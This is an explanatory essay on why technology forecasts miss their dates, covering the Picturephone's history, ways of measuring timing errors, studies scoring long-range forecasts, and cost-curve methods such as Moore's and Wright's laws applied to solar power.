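# Timing errors in technology forecasts and what they imply for AI timelines

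## What it means to get the date wrong

A technology forecast states what a future technology will do and when people will have it. Firms use these forecasts to plan factories, and governments use them to plan research. In recent years researchers have also published artificial intelligence (AI) timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated capability, usually as probability distributions over years. Many of the dates in these timelines are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Forecasts about older technologies have had time to come true or fail, so they are the closest available test of the methods.

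In that older record, forecasters repeatedly name a technology that does arrive, describe it fairly well, and miss the date by ten years or more. The technology usually arrives later than forecast, but sometimes it arrives earlier. In 1971 AT&T, then the dominant telephone company in the United States, received a marketing study that concluded there was "no market for mobile phones at any price". Utley quotes the line in *The Perils Of Market Research* from a history of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

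The timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date. It is positive when the technology arrives later than forecast and negative when it arrives earlier. The error can depend heavily on what counts as the actual date, as AT&T's Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen, shows.

### Four dates for one invention

"Arrival" can refer to four different events: the first working demonstration, the first product on sale, a competitive price, or mass use. A technology reaches a competitive price when it costs about as much as whatever people already use for the same job, and mass use when a large share of its possible users have adopted it. Someone has to choose the threshold of cost or uptake for these last two events.

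Popular accounts of the Picturephone tend to start at the 1964 New York World's Fair, where AT&T let visitors try it, but video telephones had been demonstrated decades earlier. In the foreword to *The Picturephone System*, Baird (1971) dated the first public demonstration of a one-way system, between New York and Washington, to 1927, and that of a two-way system, between two company buildings in New York, to 9 April 1930. He added that engineers had proved the idea feasible long before they had the technology to make it practical, most of which came in the 1960s. The date of first demonstration therefore moves by 34 years, from 1930 to 1964, depending on whether a demonstration counts before the technology is practical.

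The videophone's first sale also has two possible dates. AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington on 25 June 1964, according to Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was*. Subscription service for offices began in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, at $160 a month for equipment and service.

Competitive price is harder to determine, because video calling became a feature of other products and had no separate price to compare with a threshold. A three-minute call from one of the 1964 booths cost $16 to $27, according to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology. An ordinary three-minute daytime call from New York to Chicago cost $1.40 in 1965, so the video call was more than ten times as expensive. In 1986 a start-up was selling a five-phone system for $150,000. AT&T announced a home model in 1992 at $1,499, and a caller needed someone else to own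 one too. Ackerman, Chen and colleagues (1992), in *The Videophone*, a technology assessment, thought picture quality and price might decide whether it succeeded. No standalone video telephone became cheap enough. Manufacturers put cameras into computers and mobile phones that people were buying anyway, and the extra cost of a video call fell close to zero at some point between 1992 and 2010.

*The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (Knight, 2020) dates mass use to when video calling became standard on smartphones, and names the iPhone 4 of mid-2010 as one of the earliest successful large-scale rollouts. Mid-2010 is a little early, since Gizmodo observed as late as 2013 that most people kept video chats for special occasions.

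A forecast of "video telephones by 1980" that doesn't define arrival has an error of −50 years measured against the first demonstration in 1930, and +30 years measured against mass use in 2010. A timing error therefore means little unless the person reporting it says which arrival it refers to.

### What AT&T forecast, and what it sold

AT&T's executives publicly predicted mass use of the Picturephone. H. I. Romnes, the chairman, told the *New York Times* in 1968 that the service would be in "very considerable use within less than ten years", a remark reprinted in Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)*. A year later Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, predicted in Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the laboratory's magazine, that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the turn of the century,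 much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams.

According to Invention & Technology, AT&T officials expected the Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. The 1980 figure is the best supported, because NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T as predicting "perhaps one million sets in use" and perhaps a billion-dollar business. For 1975, Engadget also gives 100,000, but Digital Trends reports 50,000 sets in 25 cities.

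Sales fell far short of all these numbers. In March 1972 Molnar told his department heads, in a speech Utley quotes, that Pittsburgh had eight paying customers with 30 sets after a year and a half. Chicago, where AT&T had halved the price, had 46 customers with 166 sets and another 128 on order. Sets in Chicago peaked at 453 in early 1973, according to NYU Poly Archives, while Gizmodo reports 100 subscribers nationwide that year. The first figure probably counts sets and the second customers. Molnar's customers leased between three and four sets each, so 453 sets would belong to roughly 125 customers. Either way, the peak was under 0.05% of the forecast million. AT&T conceded that homes would probably not widely adopt the service until the 1990s, which was also too early, and in 1973 it gave up on selling it nationwide. It had spent about $500 million on development.

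### Years and ratios

If *M* is the year someone makes a forecast, *F* the year forecast and *A* the year of arrival, the error in years is *A* − *F*. The other useful measure is the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait, (*A* − *M*) / (*F* − *M*), which equals 1 for a perfect forecast. AT&T's 1970 forecast of a million sets by 1980, scored against mass use in 2010, has an error of +30 years and a ratio of 40/10, or 4. The year 2010 is a late choice for *A*, since a million people with webcams had probably made video calls before then.

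Two later forecasts can be compared with AT&T's. According to Elon University's collection of predictions, Larry Roberts, one of the creators of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, projected in 1992 that video conferencing would not be appreciable until 2005. *Distance Multimedia* (2008) acknowledges that its author's book of a dozen years earlier predicted videoconferencing would be mainstream by the end of the 1990s. Scored against 2010, the five forecasts come out as follows.

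| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Error in years | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romnes: very considerable use | 1968 | 1978 | +32 | 4.2 |
| Molnar: displaces other means of communication | 1969 | 2000 | +10 | 1.3 |
| AT&T: one million sets | 1970 | 1980 | +30 | 4.0 |
| Roberts: appreciable use | 1992 | 2005 | +5 | 1.4 |
| Videoconferencing book: mainstream | 1996 | 2000 | +10 | 3.5 |

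Molnar's row understates his error, because video calls had not displaced ordinary calls and messages by 2010 either. Even so, his forecast and the one in the last row both missed by ten years, although Molnar was looking 31 years ahead and the book only four. Comparing errors in years is misleading when forecasts looked different distances ahead, and it favours later forecasts. Nobody forecasting in 1992 could have been more than 18 years too early about something that came in 2010. A field that keeps postponing its date will therefore have smaller and smaller errors even if it has learned nothing.

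The ratio corrects for distance, but the same delay gives a much larger ratio when the forecast wait is short. A product promised for next year that takes three years has a ratio of 3, while one promised in twenty years that takes 22 has a ratio of 1.1, though both are two years late. The ratio also depends on the year of the forecast, which the records often leave unclear. If AT&T had settled on its forecast of a million in 1968 instead of 1970, the ratio would fall from 4 to 3.5. Averaging ratios can also suggest a bias toward lateness that isn't there. If one wait is twice as long as forecast and another is half as long, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes this false bias.

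Neither measure works for some forecasts. In *Service Costly, Transmitted Image Far From Perfect* (Los Angeles Times, 1986), the analyst Elliot Gold said the market for picture phones was "10 years away, at least". He gave only a minimum, so a late arrival could not have proved him wrong.

### Right direction, in hindsight

People now describe the Picturephone as right in direction and wrong in date, but for decades they called it a plain failure. A. Michael Noll, who had worked in marketing at AT&T, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that customers had little need for video calls, and elsewhere that year he wrote that there was "no need for face-to-face telecommunication". Other researchers replied in *Prospects for video telephony* that he overstated the case and that families would use video for routine social calls. They turned out to be right, but an impartial reader at the time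 had plenty of reason to side with Noll. Wiegand and Sullivan recall in *The picturephone is here. Really* that the expensive conference systems companies bought in the 1990s typically went unused. As late as 2004, Wymbs and Schnaars still treated the videophone as an extreme case of a new technology that buyers did not want, in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*.

A list of "correct but early" forecasts compiled in 2004 would have left out the Picturephone. By 2014 it belonged on the list, though the 1970 forecast had not changed. This is hindsight selection. People label a forecast "right direction" only after the technology arrives, so the sample excludes failures and technologies still pending.

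The label also depends on how broadly one describes the technology. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* (Elton, 1991) distinguishes a particular service, such as AT&T's Picturephone, from its class, video telephony. The class fails only if every member fails, so its success is always the safer forecast. Elton expected many new services to "take much longer than expected to succeed in some modified form", which describes the video call well. Almost any forecast can be defended if one describes the technology broadly enough.

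Leaving out technologies that haven't arrived makes the average forecasting error look smaller than it is. Suppose ten forecasts made in 1970 each predicted that a different technology would arrive in 1980. Four arrived on time, three arrived in 1990, and three still hadn't arrived by 2026. The average error is about four years for the seven that arrived, but at least 16.8 years for all ten, since the missing three are each at least 46 years late.

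Anecdotes are biased in the opposite direction, toward missed forecasts, because a forecast that came true on schedule makes a dull story. The magazine articles that promised picture phones around 1960 also promised voice mail, fax machines and hand-held portable phones, which all arrived, but those predictions get less attention. A set of famous late arrivals therefore can't be used to estimate the average timing error, or how often a forecast technology never arrives. Electric cars, speech recognition and neural networks have this limitation, but they can still show how a delay happens and what an analyst could have seen at the time.

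The same selection can bias a forecast as it is being made. In February 1970, Hough, Fratessa and colleagues (1970) projected demand for video calling for NASA in *A Study of Trends in the Demand for Information Transfer*. With no sales history to use, they looked at the first twenty years of the telephone, the car and television, whose use had grown by 28, 41 and 58 percent a year. They assumed that calls would grow by 40 percent a year from a base of about 1,000 sets, and considered their assumptions conservative. At a constant number of calls per set, that implies some 29,000 sets in 1980, far below AT&T's million but still far too many. Every technology in their comparison had succeeded, and Elton objects that this kind of analogy gives only an upper bound on demand because it assumes success. The better accuracy studies avoid this bias by starting with every forecast made at a given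 date and following each one, whether or not anything came of it.

### Three views of why dates go wrong

Some forecasters think a technology's arrival date follows from its cost curve. They plot its unit cost or performance against time or cumulative production, then extend the curve until it crosses the threshold for arrival. In their view, a wrong date means that someone ignored the curve or put the threshold in the wrong place.

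Others hold that the date depends on the bottleneck, the slowest missing part. The bottleneck may be in the product itself or in a complement, something separate that the product needs to be useful, such as charging stations for electric cars. Progress on other parts then does little to change the date, and the forecaster's job is to find the bottleneck and estimate when the missing part will arrive.

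The sceptics argue that no method can forecast such dates to within a decade. They think forecasters should give a wide range of years and plan for all of it.

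## The case that dates cannot be forecast, and the record behind it

Sceptics make four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. First, old forecasts are too vague to score, so nobody has shown that any method of forecasting dates works. Second, experts are far too sure of the dates they give. Third, a published forecast changes how much money and effort go into a technology, and so changes when it arrives. Fourth, some technologies depend on a discovery that nobody can schedule. If all four hold, a date set decades ahead is worth little, however careful the method.

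### Vague wording and narrow ranges

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, collected past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead to find out how reliable such forecasts are. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn little from them. One 1964 forecast, for example, was that a central data store with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users, millions or billions. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to judge right or wrong.

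Even clearly worded forecasts would have been hard to judge, because forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90 percent. Hardly anyone at the time compared the forecasts with another group's answers to the same questions or with a simple trend line, so later readers cannot tell an impressive forecast from an easy one.

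These are reasons to doubt whether anyone can forecast dates, which is a weaker conclusion than the sceptics'. Vagueness also makes fewer forecasts impossible to assess than the examples suggest. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and rejected only eight as impossible to assess. Muehlhauser had picked the documents partly for their serious analysis, so they are probably clearer than most. Mullins had more trouble finding out what had happened afterwards, and could verify only 435 forecasts.

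The evidence of overconfidence is stronger. When people give a range that they are 80 percent sure contains the true value, the range typically contains it 30 to 40 percent of the time. Asking for the low and high ends in separate steps raises that to nearly 60 percent. Technology experts are also overconfident. In reviews of their cost and performance forecasts, the outcome falls outside the stated range too often. Overconfidence may increase as people forecast further ahead. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), economic forecasters gave ranges that were too wide when looking less than a year ahead and much too narrow when looking one to two years ahead.

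Weather forecasters and bridge players are well calibrated, according to research cited in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, probably because they soon learn whether they were right. Technology forecasters may wait decades to find out. Briefings can partly make up for this delay. In one pilot study, forecasters briefed on the policy, economic and social conditions around a technology gave wider ranges than those who had no help, though a wider range may still be too narrow.

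Overconfidence is a reason to widen a range, but it does not make the middle of the range uninformative. The best-known evidence that long-range judgement is worthless is also weaker than its reputation. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected thousands of forecasts by experts about politics and economics, wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". But his scores, which Open Philanthropy reprints, were poor for both short and long forecasts, and only slightly worse for the long ones. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' stated probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average and predicted about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were 16 points and 13 percent.

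### Moving targets and missing ideas

Vanston, in *Better Forecasts*, observed that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on them. A forecast can also bring about what it rules out. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the error as less surprising than it seems, since the forecast itself provoked the discovery. A commenter replied that this makes matters worse for forecasters, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his own dismissal.

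Feedback can also make dates easier to forecast. Chip makers treated Moore's law, the forecast that computing hardware would improve at a steady exponential rate, as a target, which helped it come true. This does not always work, since AT&T spent heavily on the Picturephone and its forecasts still did not come true.

The sceptics' best claim is the one about discoveries, as a simple model shows. Suppose a technology lacks one idea, and every year brings the same small chance that someone will find it. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*). An accurate 80 percent range then runs from about 0.1*m* to 2.3*m*, or from 2 to 46 years if the average wait is 20. The range does not narrow with time. After ten years without the idea, the average remaining wait is still 20 years, so even a forecaster who reasons perfectly will move the expected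 date one year later for every year that passes without the idea.

Technologies that improve through many small steps are easier to forecast. If the same 20 years consist of ten independent steps in a row, each with an average wait of two years, the standard deviation falls from 20 years to about six, because quick steps partly make up for slow ones. But it is hard to know in advance which kind a technology will be, and past data can mislead. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in a 2010 report on disruptive technologies that forecasters who rely only on historical data expect too much gradual change and leave themselves open to surprise.

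### Failures that were only late

Steven Schnaars collected failed forecasts in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. He called most forecasts of growing markets "grossly optimistic" and blamed forecasters for extending price curves without considering technical and economic obstacles, and for overestimating how much buyers would pay. Either mistake produces a date that is too early.

Even successful products such as microwave ovens and video recorders, which both went on sale soon after the Second World War, took more than twenty years to reach a large market. Ovens seemed about to take off in the late 1960s, when consumer advocates noted that they leaked radiation if dropped from a great height. The press reported the leaks without mentioning the height, and buyers stayed away for several more years, a delay that a forecast based on cost trends would have missed.

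Several of the technologies Schnaars counted as failures, including the picture phone, have since arrived. The telephone with a built-in computer became the smartphone, and the web replaced videotex, a service that sent pages of information to a screen in the home. His examples are therefore better evidence that forecasters get dates wrong than that they misjudge what is coming, though the difference between the two errors hardly matters to a company deciding whether to build a factory. Measuring how common such failures are requires scoring a whole list of forecasts.

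### Scoring whole lists

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one independently, from 1 (a remarkable forecast that had come true) through 3 (something that might still happen) to 5 (a baffling forecast). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Direct-to-home satellite broadcasts and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best rated, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives in mining were among the worst.

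Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. That could mean several things, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found further evidence of their confidence in the book's separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave these odds between five to one against and five to one in favor, or 17 to 83 percent, so they must have rated the innovations on the main list above 83 percent. Elsewhere in the book they said they were not trying to predict the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but a prediction.

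Forecasters scored much higher in a later study, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). It covered 81 forecasts about the year 2020 made by five writers in the 1990s, one of them a novelist. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army rated how fully each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76.

Their test was easier, however. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any country had built and qualified such a system, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. This standard is much closer to first demonstration than to mass use. A weapon that appeared in 1999 scored as well as one that appeared in 2018, so the result doesn't measure timing errors. Contradictory forecasts also affect the average. In the group on weapons fired at visible targets, which scored 0.50, four of the nine statements form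 two opposed pairs. One author said that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available, and others said that aircraft would carry them, so about half of those four statements were bound to be right.

### Scoring the dates

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within a set margin of the forecast date. The margin on either side was 30 percent of the time horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast looked. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 needed the event to happen between 1997 and 2003. They compared about 300 forecasts on nine attributes, such as the field, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Kott and Perconti report that forecasts up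 to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time and longer ones 14 percent. The drop is more striking because the rule allows a 15-year forecast to miss by four and a half years but a two-year forecast by only seven months.

Mullins, a co-author, enlarged the sample in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did best, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

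Fye and colleagues also reported that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's 2018 study, which covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, supports only the part about timing. Trend forecasts succeeded 48 percent of the time, against 16 percent for expert judgement. Among events that did happen, trend forecasts missed by an average of 5.4 years and expert forecasts by 10. But in the sample she used for these tests, the events in the trend forecasts were also more likely to happen at all (52 of 78, against 19 of 58 for the experts).

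Mullins's comparison is not a fair test of either method, because it may reflect the quality of two reports as much as the value of the methods. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report on space. Without that report, trend forecasts succeed 37 percent of the time, about as often as the formal models in the same study.

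Mullins also concluded that all seven methods in the 2018 study beat an uninformed guess, but her figures don't support this for expert judgement. She put the success rate of a random guess at 21 percent by assuming forecasts of 1 to 36 years and events spread evenly over 59 years. The average forecast is then about 18 years long, its allowed window is about 11 years wide, and 11 out of 59 is close to her figure. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than 21 percent. Experts scored 17 percent in the tested sample, which is too close to 21 to count as significantly worse, but that doesn't make them better than a guess. Trends, models and scenarios did clearly beat 21 percent. Muehlhauser finds such random-guess baselines unconvincing, partly because many of the forecasts did not give a date for an event. For example, a 1978 forecast was that 55.2 percent of Canadian women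 of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, and Mullins scored the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, just outside the allowed window.

The same problem affects both teams' finding that forecasts are too early about as often as they are too late. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) reports that American manufacturing forecasts since 1950 missed in both directions. But Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in her tests had not come true. She had also removed twelve events that came more than 23 years late. Some of the 187 could never have come true late, because they described a condition in a particular year. Many of the others are overdue, and counting them would shift the balance toward forecasts that were too early.

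### How much of the sceptical view survives

The scores depend heavily on whether a study tested the date.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a success | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, looking 20–30 years ahead | At least half true by 2020 | 81% |
| Albright | 100, looking 33 years ahead | Judged good and come true by about 2000 | about 45% |
| Mullins (2018) | 435, looking 10 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 35% |
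| Fye and colleagues | Those looking 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 14% |

The lists differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the test, but the pattern is what the sceptics would expect. For a forecast more than 20 years ahead, the 30 percent rule allows a miss of six years or more in either direction. Only 94 of Mullins's 260 forecasts at that distance (36 percent) passed. The sceptics are right that in most such forecasts, the date is wrong by many years or the event never happens.

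Their stronger claim, that no method can do better than a decade, does not fit the record. More than a third of those long forecasts landed in the window, and trend forecasts missed by a median of four and a half years when the event occurred. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, reports smaller errors on its ten-year forecasts, averaging three years in one direction and one year in the other. It counts a technology as having arrived when it reaches 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. These results are weaker evidence than an outside score because TechCast reported them itself, and expert opinion apparently decided when a technology had reached 30 percent.

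Computers are the clearest exception. Albright found that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with no more than 50 percent in any other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, the average accuracy score was 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that computer forecasts were more accurate, but could not explain why. Schnaars had earlier named computing as the one industry where dazzling forecasts kept coming true.

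Albright attributes the difference to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967. If he is right, an analyst of the time could have known which forecasts to trust. But he proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, and the difference may have a simpler cause. In a field that grows quickly for decades, a loosely worded forecast such as "pervasive business use of computers" is almost certain to come true before the deadline, and a judge will mark it correct regardless of the year. Working from computing trends does not guarantee accuracy either. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who relies on exponential progress continuing, counted 78 percent of his own predictions as exactly right, while Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put his accuracy at 7 percent. To separate the two explanations, someone has to choose a trend, fix a threshold in advance, and check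 the year in which the technology crosses it.

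## The case for dating technologies by cost curves

Forecasters who rely on cost curves think the steady trends that Albright saw in computing are common in many other fields. They argue that each trend implies a date that anyone can work out by arithmetic.

Here, a technology arrives when its price becomes competitive. A cost curve cannot predict when a technology will first be demonstrated, because there are no costs to plot before then, and mass use may come years after the price becomes competitive.

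### From a curve to a date

In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If the cost today is *c* and the annual rate of decline is *r*, the cost after *t* years is *c* × e^(−*rt*). At *r* = 0.10 the cost falls by just under 10 percent a year and halves about every seven years. Setting that expression equal to the threshold cost *h* and solving for the time gives the crossover date:

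*T* = ln(*c* / *h*) / *r*

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared solar panels with an imagined rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. If that rate continued, solar would match the rival's cost in ln 3 / 0.10 = 11 years, around 2024. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at about 26 cents, less than a third of the 2013 price even before adjusting for inflation. The two papers use different price series, but solar caught up at least one year earlier than projected, and perhaps several.

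Wright's law ties cost to production instead of time. In the 1930s, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of a plane fell by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number made so far. If the cost is *c* when cumulative production is *x*₀, it becomes *c* × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*w*) when cumulative production reaches *x*. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*w*). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated *w* at 0.38 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23 percent.

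To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster first has to predict production. For solar modules to become four times cheaper, cumulative production has to grow about 38-fold, since 4^(1/0.38) is about 38. That takes between 11 and 12 years at the growth rate Lafond and colleagues measured, about 32 percent a year, and 23 years at half that rate, even though the cost curve is the same.

### How far off an ordinary curve can be

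Costs do not fall smoothly, so Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. Most earlier studies fitted a fixed trend line and treated departures from it as temporary, which can produce odd forecasts. When solar prices rose above their trend in the late 2000s, for example, a trend-line forecast showed them dropping sharply the next year.

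A forecast from a random walk can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the yearly shocks have standard deviation *K*, which Farmer and Lafond call volatility. Over *T* years the future shocks add up to a variance of *K*²*T*. The forecaster also has to estimate the average yearly change from *m* past changes, and that estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so over *T* years it contributes *K*²*T*²/*m*. The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is therefore

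*K*² × (*T* + *T*²/*m*)

When the forecast horizon *T* is longer than the historical record *m*, the error in the estimated slope matters more than all the future shocks combined.

Farmer and Lafond tested this formula by hindcast, making forecasts from only the data available at past dates and comparing them with what happened. They used 53 technologies, mostly industrial chemicals but also transistors, DNA sequencing, television sets, milk and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. The squared errors grew with distance in the way the formula implies, but were about twice as large as it predicts. The likely reason is autocorrelation. Years of fast decline tend to follow one another, and so do slow years, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of this correlation to match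 the errors, so the corrected formula's agreement with their overall size is partly guaranteed. But adjusting that one number gave a good fit at nearly all of the 20 distances.

They also found that volatility (*K*) rises with the rate of improvement (*r*). Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly 0.02 + 0.76*r*. They had no reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations.

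These errors are all in cost. They can be roughly converted into years by dividing the error in the logarithm of cost by the annual rate of decline, though this conversion is not in their paper. Suppose a technology's cost has fallen 10 percent a year for 15 years. Its volatility would be about 0.096. A fourfold fall should take ln 4 / 0.10, or 13.9 years. The squared error by then is 0.096² × (13.9 + 13.9²/15), or 0.246, and its square root is about 0.50. Dividing by 0.10 gives a standard deviation of five years. The other rows below use the same approximation, with the correlation set at Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63.

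| Fall in cost needed | Yearly shocks | Due in | Standard deviation | Chance of missing by more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Independent | 14 years | 5 years | 9% |
| Fourfold | Correlated | 14 years | 7 years | 16% |
| Tenfold | Independent | 23 years | 7 years | 17% |
| Tenfold | Correlated | 23 years | 10 years | 29% |

So a forecast from an ordinary cost curve can miss by a decade even if the underlying trend holds and the threshold is right, which supports part of the sceptics' case. But in every row the date is more likely than not to fall within ten years of the forecast, and the typical error is about as large as that of the trend forecasts Mullins scored.

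Most of the large misses in the table are late arrivals. Uncertainty about cost keeps growing after the due date, so a technology that has fallen behind may fall much further behind, whereas one that runs ahead soon reaches the threshold. For the tenfold fall with correlated shocks, lateness accounts for about 23 of the 29 percentage points. Even a forecaster who uses the curve correctly, and whose median date is unbiased, will therefore see a few very late arrivals and hardly any equally early ones. Some famous late technologies may have been late for this reason alone.

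The formula also helps explain why computer forecasts have done so well. Volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so for a given wait, a fast curve gives only a slightly more precise date. For a threshold 14 years away, the standard deviation is about four years at a 50 percent rate and five at 10 percent. Fast technologies are easier to date mainly because they reach any given threshold sooner. At a 50 percent rate, close to that of transistors, a tenfold fall takes under five years, give or take two. At 5 percent it takes 46 years, give or take 16. Misjudging the threshold by a factor of two shifts the forecast by 14 years at 5 percent but by less than a year and a half at 50 percent, so even a badly chosen threshold causes only a small error in computing.

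### Whether time or production sets the pace

If production of a technology stalls, Moore's law implies that its cost will keep falling on schedule, while Wright's law implies that the decline will nearly stop.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the two laws with four other formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. One made cost depend on the amount produced each year, to capture economies of scale, and the others combined these ideas or added a delay. They ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 unbroken years of data on cost and production. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two had enough free parameters to fit the noise as well as the trend, so it matched the past well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

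Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Someone trying to date a technology therefore gains more from knowing how erratic its record is than from choosing the right law.

The laws perform alike because, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *r* = *w* × *g* if cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*. For solar modules, 0.38 × 0.32 gives a cost decline of 12 percent a year, which matches the rate measured directly from the cost record. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of their 62 cases, so they could not distinguish the laws using their data.

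Lafond and colleagues reached a similar result on 51 technologies. Their test favoured Wright's law by giving it the true figures for future production, which no forecaster would have, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. One reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out yearly ups and downs in output. If production grows by 10 percent a year, the variance in the growth of the total is only about a twentieth of the variance in the growth of annual output, so the total follows an almost steady trend over time.

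War production offers a better test, because governments ordered weapons for reasons largely unrelated to price, and output rose and fell instead of changing steadily over time. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied a very large set of American military products from the Second World War and concluded that progress over time and production experience both cut costs, in roughly similar proportions.

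If that split applied to solar modules, halving the growth of production would slow their annual cost decline from 12 percent to 9, and a fourfold fall in cost would take about 15 years. Moore's law alone gives 11 to 12 years, and Wright's law alone gives 23. It is doubtful that wartime factories are a good guide to solar panels, but the example shows how much forecast dates can differ once production departs from its trend.

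Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth in solar production must slow before then. Under Moore's law they expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, with plausible scenarios for slower growth, they expect $12 to $15. The Moore's law forecast reaches those prices three to five years before 2050, a small difference compared with the errors in the table.

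*From Sputnik to Starship* is a recent case in which the predicted date depends much more on the production forecast. It uses Wright's law to forecast that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 now to $300 in 2040. The central scenario assumes that the mass sent to orbit keeps growing at 13.3 percent a year, its average since 2010. The cost curve became steeper around 2010, so an analyst who fitted it that year would have forecast a much later date for $300 a kilogram.

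### Solar power and the forecasts that came too late

The videophone forecasts were too early. Forecasts of cheap solar power have mostly been too late, and by margins just as large.

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, the large models of energy, economy and climate that researchers use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and every projection was below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

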